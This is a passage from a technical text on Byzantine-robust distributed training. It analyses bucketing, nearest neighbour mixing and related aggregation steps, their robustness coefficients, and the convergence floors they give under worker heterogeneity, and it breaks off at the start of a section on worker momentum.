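Mixing can backfire, because Byzantine vectors may enter the averages and drag the honest ones away. Let $y_i$ be the mixed vector that replaces $x_i$, let $V_y$ be the spread of the honest mixed vectors, and let $b$ be the distance between their mean and the original honest average $\bar x_H$. A rule with coefficient κ returns a point within $\sqrt{\kappa V_y}$ of the mixed mean, so its distance from $\bar x_H$ is at most $\sqrt{\kappa V_y}+b$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

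$$\|F(y_1,\dots,y_n)-\bar x_H\|^2\le(\kappa+1)\,(V_y+b^2).$$

The last bracket equals the mean squared distance of the honest mixed vectors from $\bar x_H$. If a mixing step always keeps it below $qV$, where $V$ is the original honest spread, the combination has coefficient $q(\kappa+1)$, which improves on $\kappa$ only if $q<\kappa/(\kappa+1)$. For the coordinate-wise median with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, $\kappa$ is 1.6, so $q$ must be below 0.62.

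No mixing step can improve the trimmed mean's coefficient, because it already equals $f/(n-2f)$, the lower bound for every rule, including rules that mix their inputs first. Applying the formula to the trimmed mean also shows that every mixing step has $q\ge f/(n-f)$, since a smaller $q$ would put the combination's coefficient below that bound.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the simplest mixing step. The server randomly shuffles the $n$ vectors, splits them into $\lceil n/s\rceil$ groups of $s$ (the last group is smaller if $s$ does not divide $n$), averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. The method resembles the median of means, an older estimator that returns the median of several group averages.

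Over the random shuffles, the average of a group containing only honest workers has expectation $\bar x_H$. The expected squared distance between two such averages is exactly $1/s$ times the mean squared distance between two honest workers. With 13 honest workers and groups of two, the expected squared distance of such an average from $\bar x_H$ is 0.46 times the honest spread.

In the earlier example of eight ones and nine zeros, groups of two work very well. The server gets eight pair averages and one leftover value, and their median is 0.5 in all but about one shuffle in 350. In those rare shuffles, every pair consists of two equal values and the leftover is a zero, so the median is still 0. An output of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.06 times the honest spread, compared with 1.6 times for the median without bucketing.

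However, one Byzantine worker controls the average of its whole group. If the $f$ Byzantine workers land in $f$ different groups, the Byzantine share of the rule's inputs rises by a factor of about $s$. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set $s=\lfloor\delta_{\max}/\delta\rfloor$, where $\delta$ is the Byzantine fraction and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest fraction that the rule tolerates. When few workers are Byzantine, the groups can be large, which brings the honest group averages close together. A rule whose own error does not shrink with $\delta$ thus gains the factor of $\delta$ that the $(\delta,c)$ criterion requires.

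| Rule after bucketing | Tolerated fraction | Published c |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1/4 − ν | 4 / (3ν(1/4 − ν)) |
| Geometric median | 1/2 − ν | 1 / (ν(1/2 − ν)) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 − ν | d / (ν(1/2 − ν)) |

The user chooses ν, a safety margin. The smallest published $c$ is about 85 for Krum (with ν = 1/8) and 16 for the geometric median (with ν = 1/4). Fedin and Gorbunov restate the three certificates for the version of the criterion that averages over honest pairs. They keep the same tolerated fractions but don't give explicit constants.

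The proof for the geometric median contains a slip. Its last line drops a factor of $1/\nu$, so the argument actually gives $c=1/(\nu^2(\frac12-\nu))$, and the proof for the coordinate-wise median inherits the error. The published constants are still valid, because sharper coefficients make up for the loss. On the groups, both medians have a coefficient of at most $1/(2\nu)$. Inserting this into the inequality for mixed vectors gives

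$$c=\frac{1+2\nu}{4\nu\,(\frac12-\nu)},$$

without the factor $d$. (This assumes that $s$ divides $n$ and equals $\delta_{\max}/\delta$ exactly. Rounding $s$ down can nearly double the constant.) The best value is about 5.8, when at most 29% of the groups can contain a Byzantine worker. The same approach gives the adapted Krum a $c$ of about 14 and certifies it for any fraction of contaminated groups below 1/2.

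Karimireddy and colleagues found that groups of two were sufficient in their experiments, and they recommended that size. They often used 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. With groups of two, the Byzantine workers can contaminate 5 of the 13 groups, or 38%, which is more than the published certificate for Krum allows.

### What a bad shuffle can do

Bucketing reduces the spread only on average over the shuffles. Allouah and colleagues show that for any fixed shuffle there are inputs whose spread bucketing does not reduce, even if all the workers are honest. If the members of each group hold identical vectors, the group averages are as spread out as the original vectors.

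The rise in the Byzantine share is a more common problem. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and groups of two, up to four of the nine groups can contain a Byzantine worker. This worst case occurs in 66% of shuffles and raises the Byzantine share from 24% of workers to 44% of groups. A trimmed mean must then drop four of the nine values at each end, which leaves only the median. A fifth Byzantine worker could give the attackers a majority of the groups. Any guarantee that covers every shuffle therefore requires a group size $s\le\lfloor n/(2f)\rfloor$, as Allouah and colleagues point out.

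Even within this limit, bucketing can increase the error in individual rounds. Suppose twelve honest workers send 0, one honest worker sends 1, and four Byzantine workers send 100. Without bucketing, the median is 0 and its squared error is one twelfth of the honest spread. With groups of two, the worker sending 1 can be left without a partner while the four Byzantine workers land in different pairs. The nine averages are then four 0s, one 1 and four 50s, so the median is 1 and its squared error is 12 times the honest spread. This happens in about one shuffle in 28.

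Averaging over all shuffles gives a fairer comparison. For any inputs from 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the expected squared error of the bucketed coordinate-wise median is at most 2.3 times the honest spread. Without bucketing, the bound is 1.6 times the honest spread, and it holds in every round. Bucketing does better with 101 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, where groups of six lower the median's bound from 1.09 to 0.48 in expectation.

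### Nearest neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues chose the groups by distance instead of at random. Their method, nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), replaces each received vector with the mean of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, itself included. The server then applies the rule to the $n$ means. NNM is deterministic, and the Byzantine share of the inputs does not rise, because each worker still contributes one vector.

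The idea came from peer-to-peer training, where there is no server and each honest machine averages the vectors nearest to its own. A server has no trusted vector to use as a centre, so NNM uses each received vector as a centre in turn. At most $f$ of the resulting means are centred on Byzantine vectors. These may be useless, but the aggregation rule applied next tolerates $f$ bad inputs.

In the example with eight ones and nine zeros, mixing replaces each input with the average of its 13 nearest vectors, counting itself. Each input of 0 is averaged with the other zeros and four ones, which gives 4/13. Each input of 1 is averaged with the other ones and five zeros, which gives 8/13, the original honest average. The mean squared distance of the honest values from that average falls from 0.237 to 0.036. After mixing, Krum and both medians return 4/13 instead of 0, and their squared error falls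 from 1.6 to 0.4 times the original mean squared distance. The trimmed mean returns 4/9 with or without mixing.

Like Krum, NNM needs the distance between every pair of vectors, so its running time is of order $dn^2$. For 1,000 workers, it must compute about 500,000 distances. Allouah and colleagues suggest approximate nearest-neighbour search to save time, although their proof covers only exact neighbours. Bucketing takes time of order $dn$ and can make Krum faster, because putting 17 workers into nine groups reduces the number of pairwise distances from 136 to 36.

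### The proof for NNM

Fix any set $S$ of $n-f$ workers that might be the honest one, and let $V$ be its spread.

1. *A neighbour average lies near the honest average.* Take any point μ, and let $y_\mu$ be the mean of the set $N_\mu$ of its $n-f$ nearest vectors. Since $N_\mu$ and $S$ have the same size, the vectors they share cancel in the difference of their means:
$$y_\mu-\bar x_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in N_\mu\setminus S}(x_i-\mu)-\sum_{i\in S\setminus N_\mu}(x_i-\mu)\Bigr).$$
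Each sum has at most $f$ terms, so the squared length of the bracket is at most $2f$ times the sum of the squared terms. The squares in each of the two sums add up to at most $\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\mu\|^2$. For the first sum, this is because no $n-f$ vectors lie closer to μ than those in $N_\mu$. Therefore
$$\|y_\mu-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{4f}{n-f}\,\operatorname{mean}_{i\in S}\|x_i-\mu\|^2 .$$

2. *Variance plus squared bias falls by a known factor.* Use each $x_j$ with $j$ in $S$ as the centre μ, and average the inequality over $j$. The mean squared distance over all ordered pairs in $S$ is $2V$, so the mixed vectors from $S$ have a mean squared distance from $\bar x_S$ of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}V$. This quantity is the spread of the mixed vectors (their variance) plus the squared shift of their mean (their squared bias).

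3. *The rule keeps the gain.* The inequality for mixed vectors, with $q=8f/(n-f)$, shows that a rule with coefficient κ has after NNM a coefficient of at most
$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

NNM helps Krum and the medians mainly because $\kappa'$ shrinks in proportion to the Byzantine fraction when that fraction is small, while the rules' own coefficients do not. With one Byzantine worker among 1,001, the coordinate-wise median has a coefficient of 1.0, and NNM lowers it to at most 0.016.

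The factor 8 can be nearly halved when few workers are Byzantine. Step 1 counts the distances from the centre to every vector in $S$, but only the vectors missing from $N_\mu$ matter, and there are at most $f$ of them. An equal number of outsiders took their places, and each outsider is at least as close to the centre as any missing vector. The missing vectors' squared distances therefore bound both sums. For the centre $x_j$, the square root of the sum of these squared distances is at most $\sqrt{(n-f)V}+\sqrt f\,\|x_j-\bar x_S\|$. Squaring this and averaging over $j$ gives

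$$q=\frac{4f}{n-f}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right)^2,$$

which is smaller than the published factor when less than about 15% of the workers are Byzantine. With 101 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, it is 0.31 instead of 0.42.

### Where the published bound breaks even

The next table applies the published formula to the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023. Each entry shows the coefficient before and after NNM.

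| Rule | 17 workers, 1 Byzantine | 17 workers, 4 Byzantine | 101 workers, 5 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.4 → 3.7 | 8.7 → 23.8 | 6.3 → 3.1 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4.6 → 2.8 | 8.3 → 23.0 | 4.5 → 2.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.43 → 0.71 | 3.9 → 11.9 | 0.35 → 0.56 |

NNM lowers the certified coefficient for Krum only when less than 9.8% of the workers are Byzantine, and for the medians only when less than 9.4% are. With 17 workers, this allows at most one Byzantine worker. When more than one ninth of the workers are Byzantine, $8f/(n-f)$ exceeds 1, so the formula cannot give a lower coefficient for any rule. For the trimmed mean, the bound is larger after mixing than before at every Byzantine fraction.

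Both figures are upper bounds, and the second compounds the slack in two proofs, so an increase does not show that mixing made the rule worse. On the eight ones and nine zeros, NNM multiplies the mean squared distance from the honest average by 0.15, while the formula's upper bound is 2.46. Determining whether mixing helps or hurts also requires lower bounds, as ranking the rules does.

### What mixing does to the true coefficient

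The input that gave MultiKrum's lower bound also gives one for NNM. Suppose that, of 17 workers, nine honest ones send 0, four honest ones send −1, and the four Byzantine ones send slightly less than 1. Each zero's 13 nearest vectors are the nine zeros and the four Byzantine vectors, which are slightly closer to 0 than the vectors at −1 are, so its mixed value is just below 4/13. Each Byzantine vector has the same 13 neighbours and therefore the same mixed value.

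Thirteen of the 17 mixed values are now identical, so every rule with a finite coefficient must return that value. MultiKrum returns the same value on this input, so the ratio of squared error to spread again approaches 1.78. In general,

$$\kappa^*(F\circ\text{NNM})\ge\frac{4f}{n-2f}$$

for every rule $F$ with a finite coefficient, where $F\circ\text{NNM}$ means NNM followed by $F$.

NNM does worsen the trimmed mean's worst case, raising its coefficient to between four and eight times the original value. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, it also raises the coordinate-wise median's coefficient from 1.6 to at least 1.78. In large groups, NNM raises the median's coefficient whenever at least a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

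The result reverses for the median and Krum when there are few Byzantine workers. The sharper factor proves that NNM lowers the median's coefficient when less than about 7.5% of the workers are Byzantine. With 101 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, it falls from 1.09 to at most 0.66. In the same setting, Krum's coefficient is at least 1.23 alone and at most 1.21 with NNM, so mixing improves its worst case, though the gap between these bounds is small. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the bounds don't show whether mixing helps Krum.

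A rule with a larger worst-case coefficient can do better on the inputs that arise in training. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, NNM raises the median's coefficient but cuts its squared error on the eight ones and nine zeros to a quarter. Allouah and colleagues found that NNM significantly improved the trimmed mean in their training experiments, and they suggest that an average-case analysis might explain why. They also trained an image classifier with 17 workers, 2 of them Byzantine, and tracked the ratio of a rule's error to the honest spread. Under both attacks shown, the ratio was lower and steadier with NNM than with bucketing.

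### Robust mixing and its peer-to-peer origin

Gaucher and colleagues generalised NNM in 2026. They call a step a robust mixing if, for a fixed $q$, it turns every rule with coefficient $\kappa$ into one with coefficient $q(\kappa+1)$. They list $q=8f/(n-f)$ for NNM and $q=4f/(n-f)$ for another step.

Their construction comes from gossip algorithms, in which machines in a peer-to-peer network repeatedly move their vectors towards those of their neighbours. Machine $i$ computes the differences $x_i-x_j$ between its own vector and the vectors it receives, adds them up with weights, and subtracts the total from $x_i$. If it could restrict the sum to the honest workers and give each a weight of $1/(n-f)$, the result would be exactly the honest average:

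$$x_i-\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in S}(x_i-x_j)=\bar x_S .$$

It does not know which workers are honest, so it replaces the sum with a robust summation. With these weights, a summation rule is robust with constant ρ if its squared error is at most

$$\rho\,\frac{f}{n-f}\,\operatorname{mean}_{j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|^2$$

for every possible honest set $S$. A server can simulate one round of this procedure for all $n$ workers, as if every machine could talk to every other, and then apply its aggregation rule to the results.

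Gaucher and colleagues derive the mixing factor from a theorem about general networks, but with a server the calculation is short. The error of the mixed vector $y_i$ is exactly the error of the robust sum. Averaging the bound over all $i$ in $S$ turns the mean squared distance into $2V$, so

$$q=\frac{2\rho f}{n-f}.$$

NNM is the special case in which the summation keeps only the $n-f$ shortest differences. Step 1 of its proof shows that ρ = 4.

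The smaller factor requires a summation with ρ = 2, which Gaucher and colleagues call CS+. The clipping pass in their adaptive Huber estimator has the same constant. It shortens the longest differences to the length of the $2f$-th longest instead of dropping them. The earlier analysis of that estimator shows that one pass from any starting point has squared error at most $\frac{2f}{n-f}$ times the mean squared distance of $S$ from that point. Starting one pass from each received vector therefore gives a mixing step with $q=4f/(n-f)$.

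With this factor, the published coefficients of Krum and the medians improve whenever fewer than about 18% of the workers are Byzantine, almost twice the limit for NNM. No mixing step can improve the trimmed mean's exact coefficient. Its published coefficient appears to improve when few workers are Byzantine, but only because the 2023 bound is loose. For the coordinate-wise median, whose exact coefficient is known, the new factor guarantees an improvement when fewer than about 12.5% of the workers are Byzantine. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the factor is 1.23, so it still cannot improve the guarantee of any rule.

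The new factor's advantage over NNM is also smaller than it appears from the published formulas. When few workers are Byzantine, the sharper analysis of NNM gives almost the same factor. The gap is largest at moderate Byzantine fractions, where clipping avoids NNM's sharp cut-off between the vectors it keeps and those it drops. In the input with nine zeros, four honest values of −1 and four Byzantine values near 1, clipping leaves every zero almost unchanged.

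### Refining the output instead of the inputs

The server can also apply the rule first and average afterwards. The centred trimmed meta-aggregator computes the output of a base rule and then returns the mean of the $n-f$ received vectors nearest to it. Step 1 of the NNM proof covers this directly, with the base rule's output as the centre μ. The mean squared distance of $S$ from that output is the spread plus the squared error, which is at most $(1+\kappa)V$. The new coefficient is therefore at most

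$$\frac{4f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

This is half the published bound for NNM. The step takes only order $dn$ operations, because the server measures distances from one point instead of $n$. For the trimmed mean, the bound equals $4f/(n-2f)$, and the input with nine zeros shows that this value is exact. The step therefore makes the trimmed mean's coefficient exactly four times as large.

Replacing the final average with one adaptive clipping pass halves the bound again, to $\frac{2f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. This is a single pass of the adaptive Huber estimator, started from the base rule's output. It improves the median's guarantee whenever fewer than about a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

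The table shows the guarantee for the coordinate-wise median with each step. The entry for NNM uses the smaller of its two factors. The bucketing entries bound the expected squared error, and the bounds in all the other entries hold in every round.

| Added step | Cost of the step | 17 workers, 4 Byzantine | 101 workers, 5 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.6 | 1.09 |
| Bucketing | dn | 2.3 (groups of 2) | 0.48 (groups of 6) |
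| NNM | dn² | 6.4 | 0.66 |
| Robust mixing with ρ = 2 | dn² | 3.2 | 0.43 |
| Mean of the n−f vectors nearest the output | dn | 3.2 | 0.43 |
| One clipping pass from the output | dn | 1.6 | 0.22 |

The trimmed mean without any extra step has coefficients of 0.44 and 0.055 in these settings, lower than every entry in the table.

Adaptive robust clipping, which shortens the longest vectors, also runs before aggregation, but it raises the guaranteed coefficient, as shown earlier. It ensures that no vector that reaches the rule is longer than the longest honest one. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the clipping length is that of the seventh-longest vector. At least three of the seven longest vectors are honest, so the clipping length can't exceed the length of the longest honest vector.

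### Mixing under the unsquared criterion

Bolatov and colleagues use NNM with their criterion, which bounds the error by $K$ times the mean distance of the honest vectors from their average. The proof is similar, but without squares it needs an extra assumption. No honest vector may lie further from the honest average than $C$ times the mean distance. The coefficient after mixing is then

$$K'=(8K+4)\,\frac{f}{n-f}\,C .$$

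They note that $C=n-f$ always works. In fact, $C=(n-f)/2$ is enough, because the deviations from the average sum to zero, so the length of the longest is at most the sum of the lengths of the others. Even with this smaller value, $K'=(4K+2)f$, which is larger than $K$ for any $f\ge1$ and does not fall as the number of workers grows.

The formula improves the bound only when the honest vectors have no strong outliers. For the geometric median with 101 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, $C$ has to be below about 1.9. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, even $C=1$ would raise the bound from 2.9 to 8.3. A small $C$ also restricts the inputs, so the resulting constant depends on the honest vectors as well as the rule. Certifying $K'$ for a training run requires evidence that the honest gradients satisfy the assumption in every round.

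### When each step is worth its cost

To get the smallest worst-case coefficient, the server should use a trimmed mean without a mixing step. This takes less computation than any rule with NNM, and no form of mixing can lower the trimmed mean's coefficient.

If the server must use the median, one adaptive clipping pass starting from the median's output gives the best guarantee for the computation it requires when fewer than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine. At higher fractions, none of these steps has been proven to lower the median's coefficient.

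Nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) is worth trying when the workers' data differ strongly and the unmixed rule fails under attack in tests. With a few dozen workers, computing the pairwise distances is usually practical, and a server that runs Krum computes them anyway. The reason to choose NNM should be its measured performance, and any certificate for the combination should use the combination's own coefficient, not the one for the unmixed rule. With 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, that coefficient cannot be certified below 1.78.

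Bucketing suits systems with many workers, few of them Byzantine, where computing $n^2$ distances would require too much computation and a guarantee in expectation is enough. The server should choose the group size $s$ so that Byzantine workers can be in at most about 30% of the groups. With 17 workers, this allows groups of two if one worker is Byzantine, but not if four are. Bucketing is a poor choice where one bad update could ruin the model, because some shuffles will be bad over thousands of rounds.

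## Turning a coefficient into a training guarantee

A robustness coefficient bounds the error of a single round, but training runs for thousands of rounds, and each one starts from a model affected by earlier errors. A convergence theorem shows how these errors accumulate.

### Exact gradients

Suppose first that each honest worker computes its gradient on all of its data, so the honest vectors differ only because the data differ. Let $Q_i$ be the loss of worker $i$ and $Q$ the average loss of the honest workers, which is what the server wants to minimise. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues assume a constant $G$ such that, at every parameter vector $x$,

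$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla Q_i(x)-\nabla Q(x)\|^2\le G^2 .$$

$G^2$ thus limits the honest spread throughout training, and it measures heterogeneity. It can be zero if all honest workers hold the same data.

Let $L$ again limit how fast the gradient changes. The server takes $T$ steps with learning rate $1/L$ and returns the model $\hat x$ at which the aggregated gradient was shortest. With an (f,κ)-robust rule, the theorem states that

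$$\|\nabla Q(\hat x)\|^2\le 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(Q(x_0)-Q^*)}{T},$$

where $Q^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The theorem bounds the gradient because the loss of a neural network is not convex, and no efficient method can find its lowest point in general.

The main part of the proof takes two lines. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the aggregated gradient and $\nabla Q(x_t)$. With learning rate $1/L$, the inequality for one training step becomes

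$$Q(x_{t+1})\le Q(x_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla Q(x_t)\|^2+\frac{1}{2L}\|e_t\|^2 ,$$

and robustness gives $\|e_t\|^2\le\kappa G^2$. Adding up the $T$ steps shows that the mean of $\|\nabla Q(x_t)\|^2$ is at most $\kappa G^2+2L(Q(x_0)-Q^*)/T$. The second term disappears with more steps, while the first is a floor that no amount of training removes.

The larger constant in the theorem comes from choosing which model to return. The server does not have the true gradients, so it picks the model whose aggregated gradient has the smallest norm. Each aggregate may be off by $\sqrt\kappa\,G$. Some step has a true gradient with norm at most about $\sqrt\kappa\,G$, so its aggregate has norm at most about $2\sqrt\kappa\,G$. The selected aggregate is no larger, so the true gradient at that step has norm at most about $3\sqrt\kappa\,G$. Squaring this bound gives a floor of $9\kappa G^2$.

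The published factor of 4 is too small. Take two honest workers with losses $x^2/2+x$ and $x^2/2-x$, and a rule with κ = 1, so that $\sqrt\kappa\,G=1$. If training starts at 2.99, the rule may return 1.99 in the first round, which moves the model to 1. If the rule then always returns twice the true gradient, the model alternates between 1 and −1, and every later aggregate has length 2. The first aggregate is therefore the shortest, so the server returns the starting point, where the squared gradient is 8.9, although the published bound approaches 4. A server that picks a step at random avoids this problem and has an expected floor of $\kappa G^2$.

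### The floor is real

The eight ones and nine zeros can be turned into a training problem. Worker $i$ has the loss $(x-a_i)^2/2$, with $a_i=1$ for eight honest workers and $a_i=0$ for the other five honest workers. The four Byzantine workers send gradients as if their $a_i$ were 0. The variance of the honest gradients is 0.237 at every $x$, so $G^2=0.237$. Training with the median converges to $x=0$, while the average honest loss is minimized at $x=8/13$. The squared gradient of that average loss at 0 is 0.379, which is exactly $\kappa G^2$ with $\kappa=1.6$.

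No method can remove the floor entirely. The earlier example of 13 zeros and four ones becomes a training problem in the same way. Its two possible honest optima are 4/13 apart, so any answer is at least 2/13 away from one of them. In general, this argument shows that some problem leaves a squared gradient of at least

$$\frac{f}{4(n-2f)}\,G^2 .$$

When the Byzantine fraction stays well below one half, this is of order $(f/n)G^2$, the lower bound that Allouah and colleagues use as their benchmark. They call a coefficient of order $f/n$ optimal because the floor $\kappa G^2$ then shrinks at the same rate as the lower bound.

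"Optimal" in this sense ignores constants. For 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the 2023 proof gives the trimmed mean a coefficient of 3.9. This has the right order, but the resulting floor is 35 times the lower bound, compared with four times when the exact coefficient is used.

### Heterogeneity that grows with the gradient

Bounding the spread of honest workers' gradients by a single constant $G$ is often unrealistic. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from least-squares regression with two honest workers and one parameter $x$. One worker's gradient is $x$ and the other's is 0, so the spread is $x^2/4$, which has no upper limit.

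They therefore use a condition with two constants:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla Q_i(x)-\nabla Q(x)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla Q(x)\|^2 .$$

In the regression example, the average gradient is $x/2$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$. Roughly, $G$ measures how far apart the workers' minima are, and $B$ measures how much their gradients differ in scale. $G^2$ is at least the spread at the minimum of $Q$, since the last term is zero there.

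For convex losses, one can compute valid constants. Suppose $Q$ is μ-strongly convex, which implies that $\|\nabla Q(x)\|^2\ge 2\mu(Q(x)-Q^*)$, and no worker's gradient changes faster than $L_{\max}$ per unit of distance. Then $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$ is always large enough, with $G^2$ equal to twice the spread at the minimum. This value of $B^2$ can be much larger than necessary. In the regression example it is 3, although 1 is enough.

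### Gradient descent with inexact gradients

Gaucher and colleagues show that the new condition reduces Byzantine training to an older problem. Combining it with (f,κ)-robustness gives

$$\|F_t-\nabla Q(x_t)\|^2\le\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|\nabla Q(x_t)\|^2 .$$

The server therefore runs gradient descent with an inexact gradient, whose error has a fixed part and a part proportional to the gradient. The analysis no longer has to include workers or attacks.

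The proportional part cancels some of the progress. Inserting the bound into the inequality for one step multiplies the progress term by $1-\kappa B^2$, which must be positive. If $\kappa B^2$ reaches 1, the error can be as long as the gradient itself, and the aggregated gradient can be zero far from any minimum. When $\kappa B^2<1$, *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that the mean squared gradient over $T$ steps is at most

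$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2L\,(Q(x_0)-Q^*)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

For strongly convex losses, the final excess loss is at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}+e^{-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-\kappa B^2)T}\,(Q(x_0)-Q^*).$$

Heterogeneity magnifies the differences between rules. The next table uses the best proven coefficients for 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. It gives floors for the mean squared gradient in multiples of $G^2$.

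| Rule | κ | B² must be below | Floor, B = 0 | Floor, B² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.44 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Adaptive Huber estimator | 1.6 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.6 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Geometric median | 1.89 | 0.53 | 1.89 | 34 |
| MultiKrum, m = n−f | 2.32 | 0.43 | 2.32 | no guarantee |
| Krum | 5.60 | 0.18 | 5.60 | no guarantee |

Without the proportional part, the geometric median's floor is 18% above the coordinate-wise median's. At $B^2=0.5$ it is more than four times as high, so a small improvement in a proof can matter greatly. The bound on training time also grows. At this value of $B^2$, the median may need five times as many steps as exact gradient descent, and the trimmed mean 1.3 times as many. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether every method must slow down in this way.

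The reduction also lets us use results on faster methods. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to $L/\mu$, while accelerated methods need only about $\sqrt{L/\mu}$. Gaucher and colleagues prove that an accelerated method works if $\kappa B^2$ is below about $\sqrt{\mu/L}$, whereas earlier analyses with the same kind of error required it to be about $\mu/L$ or less. The accelerated method therefore needs fewer rounds than ordinary gradient descent but tolerates fewer Byzantine workers or less heterogeneity.

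### A limit below one half

Heterogeneity also lowers the fraction of Byzantine workers that any method can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that a guarantee is possible only if

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that even then some strongly convex problem leaves an excess loss of at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Of 17 workers, nine have data that carry no information about the parameter, so their gradients are always zero. Four have the loss $x^2/2$ and four have $(x-z)^2/2$. One of these groups of four is Byzantine, and the server cannot tell which. If the second group is honest, the average honest gradient is $\frac{4}{13}(x-z)$ and the honest spread is $\frac{36}{169}(x-z)^2$, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=36/16=2.25$. The same is true if the first group is honest. The correct answer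 is 0 if the first group is honest and $z$ if the second is, and $z$ can be arbitrarily large. At $B^2=2.25$, the limit is exactly 4/17.

The paper's proof replaces the nine uninformative workers with workers whose losses are nearly flat. If the Byzantine fraction is at or above the limit, these losses can be arbitrarily flat while the two candidate minima move apart. Below the limit, $B$ requires these losses to have some slope, which bounds the distance between the minima.

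Allouah and colleagues also trained a digit classifier with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit. Every rule they tried failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A limit of one quarter would correspond to $B^2=2$, but the experiment does not establish that value because all the rules ran after NNM, which has a coefficient of at least $4f/(n-2f)$. The rules' guarantees could therefore fail at a Byzantine fraction well below the limit that applies to any method.

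### The trimmed mean reaches the limit

For the trimmed mean, κ is exactly $f/(n-2f)$. The condition $\kappa B^2<1$ then reads $fB^2<n-2f$, which rearranges to

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Gradient descent with a trimmed mean therefore has a guarantee whenever any method can have one. Inserting the same coefficient into the floor for strongly convex losses gives

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}=\frac{1}{2\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 ,$$

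which is four times the lower bound for every $n$, $f$ and $B$ within the limit.

Allouah and colleagues published the first half of this argument in 2023. They noted that a rule with coefficient $f/(n-2f)$ would tolerate every Byzantine fraction up to the limit, but they knew of no such rule. They relied instead on NNM, which gives an error of the right order but tolerates a smaller fraction. The Huber estimator of Gaucher and colleagues also gives an error of the right order, for Byzantine fractions up to $1/(2+6B^2)$. For $B^2=1$ that is one eighth of the workers, compared with one third for the trimmed mean.

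The remaining factor of four disappears if we compare the trimmed mean only with other rules that have a finite coefficient. The general lower bound also covers servers that return a point between the two candidate answers. A rule with a finite coefficient cannot do this when $n-f$ workers agree, because it must return their common vector.

For example, suppose nine honest workers have the loss $x^2/2$, the other four have $1.8(x-1)^2$, and the four Byzantine workers copy the nine. Thirteen gradients are identical at every $x$, so every rule with a finite coefficient trains the model to 0, where the square of the average honest gradient is 1.227. These losses satisfy the heterogeneity condition with $B^2=1$ and $G^2=1.534$, for which the trimmed mean's guaranteed floor is also $\frac45G^2=1.227$, so no other rule with a finite coefficient can have a better guarantee. The same construction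 works for every $f\ge1$ and every $B$ within the limit, if the ratio of the two curvatures (3.6 in the example) is $(n-2f)(1+B^2)/(n-(2+B^2)f)$.

### Why noisy gradients need memory

In practice, workers compute gradients on small random batches. Let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of one worker's gradient around its mean. The expected honest spread is then at most $G^2+B^2\|\nabla Q\|^2+\sigma^2$, and the floor contains $\kappa\sigma^2$ as well as $\kappa G^2$. With small batches, $\kappa\sigma^2$ can be much larger than $\kappa G^2$.

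A better aggregation rule cannot remove this term. Karimireddy and colleagues proved this for every permutation-invariant method, meaning one whose result stays the same if the workers' vectors are relabelled afresh in each round. A server that applies a standard rule to the current vectors and keeps no record of who sent what belongs to this class. Their theorem assumes that all honest workers sample from the same data and that $f\ge4(1+\log t)$. For any such method there is then a μ-strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss after $t$ rounds is at least of order

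$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

Byzantine workers can shift the apparent gradient by about $\sigma\sqrt\delta$ by imitating honest outliers, as in the earlier lower bound for a single round. One such shift is harmless, but if it recurs in the same direction every round, training on the loss $\mu x^2/2$ settles where the true gradient balances the shift. This point is about $\sigma\sqrt\delta/\mu$ from the minimum, and the excess loss there is $\delta\sigma^2/(2\mu)$. A smaller learning rate averages out random noise but does not reduce this constant bias.

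The condition on $f$ limits this theorem to large groups, because the proof needs enough Byzantine workers for the imitation to succeed in every round. Covering 1,000 rounds requires at least 32 Byzantine workers, and with four the theorem covers only the first round. Small groups are still vulnerable, because an imitation that usually succeeds is enough to bias training. In the earlier example with 17 workers, four Byzantine workers succeeded in 96% of rounds.

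### What worker momentum changes

A server that follows each worker over time can do better. With worker momentum, an honest worker sends

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t$$

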